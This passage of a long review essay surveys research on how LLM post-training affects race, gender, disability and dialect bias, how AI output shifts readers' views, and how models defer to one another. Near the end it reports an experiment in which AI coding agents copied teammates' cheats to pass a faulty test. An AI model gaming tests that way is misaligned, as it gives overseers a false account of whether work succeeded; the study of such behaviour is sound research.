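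The documents are better evidence of what companies told evaluators than of why they did so. Managers who feared a scandal might write the same instructions as managers who thought sexism was wrong. An interest in the outcome also doesn't disqualify the companies as agents of socialisation, since a father who praises his daughter for clearing the table benefits from her doing it too.

The norms that evaluators enforce can also favour some groups without anyone intending it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models tended to give lower scores to text in African American Language, and were about 4 per cent less accurate on it. A model trained with such scores would learn to write more like white middle-class Americans, even if evaluators had instructions to treat all races equally.

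Post-training often teaches a model what is proper to say rather than what is true. Lyman and colleagues quote a benchmark under which models should be cautious about saying that Black people have the highest unemployment rate, even where this is accurate, because it could spread a stereotype. Many human sanctions work the same way, so guests at a dinner party may all believe something that none of them would say aloud.

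### Choosing between job applicants

Researchers can test how feedback affects a ranking by giving the same decision to base models and tuned models (those that have had post-training). *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest such comparison. (Thaler here is the economist Michael Thaler, not the Thaler of the Dolma study.) It tested 20 tuned models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine base models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment.

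For each occupation, the team generated 100 fictional candidates with different education, experience and skills. They made eight versions of each CV, which stated openly whether the candidate was male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model then chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The candidates in a pair also differed in their qualifications, so the team used a regression to separate the influences:

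log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β_d (d_i − d_j) + effect of qualifications + effect of order

Here d is 1 if a candidate belongs to a group and 0 otherwise, and β_d measures how much membership helps or hurts the candidate. For women in the tuned models, β_d was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is 1.13, these models chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 times in every 100 contests between the two.

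| How much more or less often they chose or replied to | Women | Black candidates | Disabled candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 3% more | 2% more | 3% less |
| Tuned models | 13% more | 8% more | 6% less |
| Human employers | 4% more | 32% less | 41% less |

All 20 tuned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The results for disability varied more, with some models favouring disabled candidates and others penalising them.

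The human figures come from a meta-analysis of 169 experiments between 2005 and 2020, in which researchers sent employers fictional applications and counted the positive replies. The comparison is rough because employers in such experiments often have to infer race from a name, and they can reply to several applicants or to none. The models read a plain statement of race and had to pick one of two people. The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Fortune 500 companies in which Black applicants received only about 9 per cent fewer replies. But both human benchmarks show a penalty for Black applicants, while the tuned models showed an advantage.

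To isolate the effect of post-training, the team compared ten tuned models with their base versions. Post-training made the advantages for women and for Black candidates about five times as large (increases of 396 and 413 per cent), and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large (an increase of 152 per cent).

Tuned models also gave all three groups more credit than other candidates for the same general skills. When a CV listed no work experience, they marked all three groups down further, as an employer might if they assumed the worst about missing information. Women without experience still had an advantage over similar men, but a smaller one. The advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations.

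### What the hiring results mean

The tuned models favoured Black candidates, although models that simply inherited a racial hierarchy from human writing should have penalised them. This suggests that feedback can do more than suppress insults. Evaluators and example answers repeatedly affirm racial and gender equality, and the models may have extended this into a mild preference for groups they often saw defended, even if no evaluator asked for it. If so, post-training taught a norm that applies to new situations, although the norm differs from equal treatment.

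For gender, the models exaggerated a small advantage that women already had in the human experiments. This doesn't mean women have an advantage at work in general, because replies to job applications are weak evidence about pay, promotion or who does the housework.

The base models in the table showed almost no hierarchy, but they barely responded to qualifications either, so their results are weak evidence that pretraining carried little hierarchy and post-training created the effects. Pseudo R², which measures how well the regression accounts for the choices, was about zero for the base models and 0.29 for the tuned ones. A model that chooses almost at random between a novice and an expert will also look even-handed about race, whatever it learned in pretraining. A pair of CVs followed by instructions to answer "1" or "2" is an odd document for a base model to continue, and the team had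 to leave out one base model because it needed too many attempts to give valid answers.

After post-training, the models responded more strongly to everything. The weight they gave to each qualification rose by between 235 and 352 per cent, so the demographic effects are easier to compare in years of education. In the ten pairs, being a woman was worth about 1.2 extra years of education to the base models and 1.3 to the tuned ones. Being Black was worth 0.9 extra years before post-training and 1.0 after. Being disabled counted against a candidate as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education before post-training, but only 0.9 fewer afterwards.

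By this measure, post-training hardly changed the advantages for women and Black candidates and nearly halved the penalty for disability. The original measure is still the relevant one when two candidates are equally qualified, because nothing else separates them. But the percentages reflect a general increase in responsiveness at least as much as a change in the treatment of any particular group.

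Wang and colleagues searched OLMo 3's published post-training data for the source of the difference between the groups. The data include 110,295 safety examples, which teach a model how to handle harmful requests. Disability appeared in 4.6 per cent of them, race in 5.1 per cent and gender in 5.8 per cent. The gap was wider among examples containing arguments for a group's equality, where disability appeared 40 per cent less often than race and 34 per cent less often than gender.

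The team also measured how mentioning each group affected OLMo 3's internal calculations. In the final layer (the last stage before the output), post-training moved the effect of mentioning that a candidate was Black or a woman towards hiring, and the effect of mentioning that a candidate was disabled slightly away from it.

This explanation is plausible and fits Zajko's point that feedback covers some inequalities better than others. But with only three groups, many other differences between them could explain the pattern. Disability may also affect how someone does a particular job, and a model could have learned this from ordinary text. A better test would be to add examples that argue for disabled people's equality to the training data, repeat the post-training and see whether the penalty shrinks.

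### Dialect and the case for concealment

The CVs in this experiment stated each candidate's race and gender, and feedback about race and gender probably has the most effect when they are stated. A model might behave differently if it had to infer them. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that post-training conceals bias by teaching a model to state the unbiased answer while leaving a biased association to drive its decisions.

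The best-known early evidence for this comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which sociolinguists play recordings of different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They gave language models tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. They then measured the probability each model assigned to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the writer, without mentioning race in any of the prompts.

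The models linked the versions in African American English with more negative words and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was the defendant's writing, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. These results come closer to showing a ranking than most of the evidence about gendered pronouns, because they concern prestige and punishment.

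Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated how favorable the models' word associations were on a scale from −2 to 2. When a prompt named African Americans, the rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For words linked with African American English, it moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. The researchers suggest that evaluators knew to look for open racism, but that the common feedback datasets had no examples teaching models to treat speakers of African American English and Standard American English equally. The formula would predict this result if evaluators had never compared the relevant answers.

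The comparison rests on nine prompts and two models that may have differed in other ways, so it can't rule out a modest improvement. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten newer models, some base and some tuned, on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, African American English made negative words about 17 per cent more likely. All ten models showed this tendency for roommates, so post-training had not reliably removed it.

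The effect was small, however. As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialects with trivial contrasts, such as liking red or liking blue, and found that the dialects had only a modestly larger effect. African American English also made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely as descriptions of a roommate. A coherent stereotype should raise one and lower the other, so part of the effect may come from how models handle less familiar text.

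Naming the group doesn't always reduce bias, either. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English grew when both dialect versions of a tweet were presented together, and grew again when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans rather than their dialect, which may explain the different result. Feedback could train a model to be careful about a group of people without making it as careful about their dialect.

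Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This feedback reduced the bias for several traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when the two versions appeared together.

### Passing the explicit test

Psychologists have long known that people who sincerely support equality can still be quicker to link men with science, for example. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, report a similar split in tuned models, which pass direct tests of prejudice but show stereotypes in tasks adapted from psychology. Their slides on this research, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, include GPT-4's response to the claim that women are bad at managing people. GPT-4 called the claim a stereotype without evidence and added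 that leadership depends on skill and experience.

The same split appears in medicine. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* describes 12,000 word-association tests in a clinical setting. The average scores were 0.61 for race, 0.56 for socioeconomic status and 0.40 for gender, where zero means no bias.

These studies show that associations exist in tuned models, but they don't compare the models with their base versions. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*. They asked each version directly how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to revolvers and white to wallets. They also tested it indirectly by asking it to assign the words "black" and "white" to objects or traits. On the direct questions, the share of biased answers fell from 49.6 per cent in the base model to 8.1 per cent in the tuned one. On the indirect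 task, where random answers would give 50 per cent, it rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

Sun and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations and found that the tuned model tended to treat "black" as a colour when the context was ambiguous. They argue that its learned caution about race was therefore never triggered. When they altered the calculations in a smaller tuned model so that it treated the words as racial terms, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

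Much of the apparent increase in prejudice may therefore not concern race. Revolvers are often black, and English has many phrases in which black is bad, such as "black mark" and "blackmail". When the researchers used names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model gave the biased answer 38.5 per cent of the time, which is below chance. It leaned against the stereotype, much as the tuned models did when choosing between Black and white job applicants. The base model's figure on the direct questions was also close to chance, which again makes it hard to tell a lack of prejudice from difficulty with the task.

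### Newer models and what lies beneath their answers

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts. They conclude that models avoid stereotypes when a question looks like a test of bias but reproduce them in less obvious tasks.

Their figures support this only in part. When a prompt openly asked a model to choose between groups for a position or a resource, the models refused 16.1 per cent of the time, but 98 per cent of the answers they did give matched the stereotype, more than the 81.5 per cent in the less obvious task of completing a sentence. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, and they tested no base models.

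Models were more willing to praise a high-ranking group than to insult a low-ranking one. When asked to fill a blank with the name of an Indian caste, they refused 8.7 per cent of prompts with negative descriptions such as "polluted", but only 1 per cent of those with positive descriptions such as "pure". Evaluators are likely to notice insults but overlook compliments. Yet calling Brahmins pure implies that other castes are less pure, so a model can maintain the caste ranking without insulting anyone.

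But filling in such a blank doesn't show that a model would treat Brahmins better. A sociologist of caste completing the sentence would probably choose "Brahmin" too, because that is the stereotype. Connell's schoolboys similarly knew the ideal of toughness without living up to it. People need to recognise a stereotype to object to it, so a model that had lost every such association would be worse at spotting prejudice.

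A more important question is whether the association affects other decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an effect inside three small tuned models. They compared a model's internal activity after statements by experts and by beginners, and used the difference to measure the model's internal estimate of a user's competence. Increasing this estimate in one model raised the share of job candidates the model accepted from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent, and decreasing it lowered the share to 24.8 per cent.

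The measure varied with users' race, gender and income, even where the difficulty of the models' answers hardly did. So a model can appear to treat people alike while processing them differently. But the differences did not consistently follow the social hierarchy, since one model internally represented low-income, Hispanic and Black users as more competent. Fuentes and Mueller's results also cannot show whether pretraining or post-training produced the differences, because there were no base versions to compare.

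Some evidence suggests that post-training does more than hide bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the writer's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the tuned models did. Completing a sentence looks much less like a test of prejudice than answering a direct question does, so this improvement is hard to explain by saying that tuned models refuse obvious tests.

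Post-training roughly tripled the odds that OLMo 3 would make the worker in a story a woman, but the ranking of jobs by women's share still followed the stereotypes. "Removed" and "hidden" therefore both describe the evidence on gender poorly. This pattern could arise if evaluators gave every story about a woman the same small bonus, which, under the formula for feedback, would raise the odds of a woman by the same factor in every job. With a factor of 3.14, women's share of carpenters might rise from 5 to 14 per cent, and their share of nurses from 90 to 97 per cent. A general preference for female characters would thus weaken the stereotype about carpenters and strengthen the one about nurses.

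Post-training can also change women's share more in some jobs than in others. In the first OLMo, it rose far more in engineering and architecture than in construction. One would expect this if the people who wrote and judged the training examples cared about women entering the professions but thought little about manual work, although nobody has yet traced the difference to the examples.

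## Do model outputs help to maintain hierarchy?

A mother who learned as a girl to defer to men may teach her daughter to do the same. A model that has learned a similar pattern passes it on only if people, or other models, act on what it writes. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. A model that only reflected culture would leave the hierarchy as it was. To work as an engine, models have to produce text that ranks people, and the text has to change what readers think or do. Those readers then have to write differently, and developers have to train new models on that writing.

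Such a loop could maintain a hierarchy without exaggerating it. Suppose that, without any influence from models, men would make up 60 per cent of the pharmacists in people's stories in one decade, 55 per cent in the next and 50 per cent in the third. From the second decade on, models write 30 per cent of all stories and exactly copy the proportions in the previous decade's text. Men would then make up 56.5 per cent of pharmacists in all stories in the second decade and about 52 per cent in the third. The models would delay the change without adding any bias of their own. A norm that parents pass on imperfectly needs something to restore it, and out-of-date text could help slightly to do so.

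### Younger women and older men

Most stereotypes are hard to compare with the facts, but those about age can be checked against official statistics. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found no clear difference between the ages of women and men in the American workforce since 2009. Yet in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, the women were younger than the men. In the sales industry, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but younger in Google's images.

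Text showed the same pattern. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, represented 3,495 social categories, including occupations. The more strongly the model linked a category with men, the more strongly it linked that category with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

Age matters for hierarchy because older workers tend to be more senior. Online, men were more likely to look older than women in jobs with higher status and pay, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so status and pay each account for about 1 per cent of the variation.

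The researchers also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. When the prompt gave a woman's name instead of a man's, the imaginary applicant was 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100, giving older applicants higher scores. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's, so thirty extra years would raise it by 1.2 points more. This difference matters mainly when an employer reads only the highest-scoring applications.

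Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored above young men, so the scores did not consistently rank men above women. This partly agrees with the hiring experiment in which tuned models slightly favoured women. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that a preference for young women and older men could still bring women into junior jobs and keep them there.

A real applicant would supply her own dates, so the invented difference in experience matters most when users let the program fill in the details. The experiment is good evidence that one model from 2024 linked seniority with men, but weaker evidence that this link would keep many women from getting a job.

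### What suggestions do to the people who read them

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested whether a model can change the opinions of people who write with its help. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third read the model's arguments as a list before writing.

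On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the program's position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole change. About 30 per cent of those who saw the suggestions accepted none of them, but their views shifted too.

In the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants again moved towards the position that the program favoured, while the control group did not. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made a difference. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the program had influenced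 them.

This resembles internalisation more than obedience, because nobody rewarded the participants for agreeing and they believed the new opinion was their own. Dolan quotes several possible explanations from Williams-Ceci. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from what they wrote, or find the program's arguments easier to remember. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

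None of the topics was gender, and people may hold firmer views about women and men than about school tests. The researchers also made the program argue for one side, whereas an ordinary writing assistant might only offer "she" after "nurse". But a small effect could matter if it reached enough people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* notes that many people using the same biased model could shift a whole population's position. A single model nudges all its users in the same direction, whereas some of parents' influences cancel out because parents teach different things.

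### Experiments on gender

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) studied gender stereotypes directly, in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose the traits that best fitted their first impressions. Without advice, they tended to choose traits that people associate with the stranger's sex. They then judged new faces with advice they believed came from an AI, although in the first two experiments the researchers had highlighted certain traits themselves.

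Advice that matched the stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the usual pattern. In the second experiment, participants given stereotyped advice showed 46 per cent as much stereotyping as the advice contained. With the opposite advice, their choices went 29 per cent as far in the other direction. Participants were as willing to accept masculine traits for women as feminine ones, but resisted feminine traits for men. Both effects also occurred when GPT-3.5 worked the traits into short descriptions of each person.

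Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more easily than advice that goes against the stereotype. Part of this difference may arise because participants leaned towards the stereotype before they had any advice. Even if both kinds of advice moved them equally far, the stereotyped advice would leave their choices further from neutral. The researchers also measured the effect while the advice was on the screen, which doesn't show that anyone's view of women had changed.

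Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to showing this by asking for people's judgements before showing them the program's. They built a small version of the loop, using faces instead of text. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65 per cent of the time. New participants, who saw the program's answer after giving each of their own, answered "sad" about 50 per cent of the time at the start and 61 per cent by the end. The bias did not grow when people took the program's place.

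The program exaggerated the bias because the people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it kept a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every face as "sad". If the faces don't help predict the answer, always choosing the more common answer produces the fewest errors.

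People also deferred to answers because they believed the answers came from an AI. Participants changed their own answers in 11 per cent of disagreements when they knew that the other judge was a person, and in 32 per cent when the researchers passed off another person's answers as an AI's. In the terms of expectation states theory, participants seem to have given the AI a higher rank.

In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then briefly viewed pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. Afterwards, participants chose the White man 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. Women's share of the choices fell from about 46 to 42 per cent. A control group that looked at abstract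 patterns showed no significant change.

Google's search results had a similar effect on beliefs about age. Guilbeault and colleagues asked some of their 459 participants to find and upload a picture of someone in each of several occupations, then estimate the average age of people in that job. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. But participants chose their own pictures, so much of this gap could reflect what they already believed.

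A control group helps to separate the two. People in this group, who had searched for unrelated things such as apples, gave estimates about 2.2 years lower for jobs they thought of as women's than for jobs they thought of as men's. Looking at pictures of the jobs widened this gap by about 0.8 years, which is a more cautious measure of the pictures' effect.

Together these experiments are strong evidence that biased output can change people's judgements within minutes. They provide little evidence about whether the change lasts. Glickman and Sharot leave that question open, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. A child hears the same correction for years from people she can't avoid, but few users depend on a writing program in that way. AI output can also improve judgements, since accurate advice made Glickman and Sharot's participants more accurate.

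### From readers to new text

Williams-Ceci's participants filled in a survey and wrote essays, and the essays contained the program's opinions. This is the most direct route from model output to new human text. The influence can also spread to people who never use a chatbot, because writers imitate what they read.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* reviews studies in which stylistic variety fell on Reddit and in scientific writing as people began to use language models. In another study, model-written college application essays resembled those of wealthier applicants and differed less from one another than human essays did. These changes are what one would expect if many people used the same few programs, but the timing does not prove that chatbots caused the fall in variety.

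This is better evidence about style than about hierarchy. If successful essays increasingly sound like those of wealthy applicants, the class ranking in admissions may become harder to challenge, because everyone treats one group's style as good writing. But a more uniform style can also protect people. The review reports that readers can infer less about an author's personality and background from text that a model has rewritten. A speaker of African American English could use a chatbot to remove the features an employer might mark her down for. The low opinion of her dialect would remain, however, and employers would have even fewer chances to see the dialect used in competent professional writing.

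Models also rewrite text that other models have written. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models, each of which rephrased, continued or took inspiration from the previous version. After 50 steps, the texts often differed from what the researchers would have expected from the first step alone. Texts that began differently tended to become more alike, especially when the instructions gave the model more freedom.

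A bias too small to notice in one retelling can become large over many. Suppose that each retelling changes the share of managers who are women from x to 0.9x + 0.03. If women are half the managers in the original stories, one retelling reduces their share to 48 per cent, a change few readers would notice. After 20 retellings, it is 32 per cent. Whatever its starting value, the share approaches 30 per cent, the only value that the formula leaves unchanged.

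Perez and colleagues measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, not gender. They also cite an earlier experiment in which chains of models showed human-like biases towards gender stereotypes. But chains without people don't show what happens in ordinary use, where people edit, reject and argue with what a model writes.

### From new text to new models

The web text that developers collect now includes some written by models. Perez and colleagues summarise research in which each model trained on the output of the one before. In some cases, the models converged on the most likely outputs and the rarer ones disappeared.

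The pharmacist example shows how this could happen to a minority group. In the first model's training text, 60 per cent of pharmacists are men. Each model learns the proportion perfectly, but writes at a temperature of 0.7, which slightly favours the more likely word. The table shows men's share of pharmacists in each model's training text in two cases. In the first case, later models learn only from the previous model's output. In the second, people still write half of the training text, and 60 per cent of the pharmacists in that half are men.

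| Model | Trained only on the previous model's output | Half from the previous model, half from people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 64% | 62% |
| Third | 70% | 63% |
| Fourth | 77% | 64% |
| Fifth | 84% | 65% |
| Sixth | 92% | 65% |

In the mixed case, the share levels off at about 66 per cent, so developers can limit the drift by continuing to add human writing. But this works only while the share in human writing stays at 60 per cent. If people read the models' stories and begin to write about more male pharmacists, the human half of the text will hold the overall share down less.

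The drift can also go the other way. Text from a post-trained model such as OLMo 3 would add women engineers to the next corpus while preserving the familiar order of jobs. The penalty tuned models gave disabled job applicants could spread in the same way if the models' reasons for rejecting them appeared in published text.

The evidence is weakest on this question. In the research on collapse, researchers deliberately trained each model on the previous one's output, and the homogenisation review describes a loss of variety, which is not the same as a ranking. To show that the loop maintains a gender hierarchy, researchers would have to trace a specific ranking from one model's output into human writing, and then into a model trained on that writing. They would also need a comparison model trained on similar text by people who had not read the first model's output.

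A model's output can also help to maintain a hierarchy even if nobody reads any text it writes. If an employer uses a model's scores to fill senior posts and the scores favour older men, staff will see older men in charge and may conclude that older men make better leaders. Ridgeway's argument about resources predicts this result.

### Models that defer to one another

Models now work together in teams, so a hierarchy could operate among them without people. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapts Joseph Berger's experiment on who holds firm in a disagreement. Two models read the same film review and rated how positive it was. Each then learned the other's status and rating, and could change its own rating. Barkett counted a model as deferring when it moved its rating towards its partner's.

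Barkett paired two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, describing one as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. The junior deferred in 59 per cent of trials and the senior in 24 per cent, although they had identical abilities.

Barkett then paired GPT-4.1-nano with a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The weaker model deferred in about three-quarters of trials or slightly more, whichever title it had, and Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweighed the labels. But the labels made a large difference to the stronger model, which deferred in 37 per cent of trials as the senior partner and about 75 per cent as the junior, roughly as often as the weaker model.

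These labels were explicit ranks. A model that defers to a "team leader" may only be following what looks like an instruction, whereas nobody tells the members of a jury to defer to men. The experiment shows that models act on a hierarchy when someone describes one. To test whether they create one when nobody has described it, researchers could replace the titles with women's and men's names and see who defers to whom.

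Models also pick up habits from their peers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of AI agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 7 per cent of agents working alone. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. A teammate's example therefore influenced agents more than the sanction that followed it, which fits the finding that models in NormGym learned little from seeing others penalised.

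Agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record marked it as rejected. The example also showed them how to pass a test that honest work would fail, so they had a reason to copy it besides fitting in. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time instead of copying the cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so it is unclear whether agents would copy a teammate who sorted job applicants unfairly.

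A group of models can develop a bias that none of its members has alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a game in random pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points if not. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and their instructions didn't mention a group, but each group still settled on one letter.

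Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first turn. The bias came from how agents reacted to their experience. In a version with only the letters M and Q, agents with one history of failed matches chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, agents chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Over many rounds, this asymmetry led the whole group to settle on M.

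Testing each model separately for bias would therefore miss some of what a team of models does. But the agents were choosing between letters, and nobody is better off if they settle on M rather than Q. This would become a hierarchy only if the agents settled on a convention that favoured one group of people over another, such as whose complaints to answer first.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to that letter. More were needed when the models tended to favour the letter being replaced. They cite experiments with people in which a committed minority of 25 per cent was enough to change a convention, and studies that put the figure at 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership.
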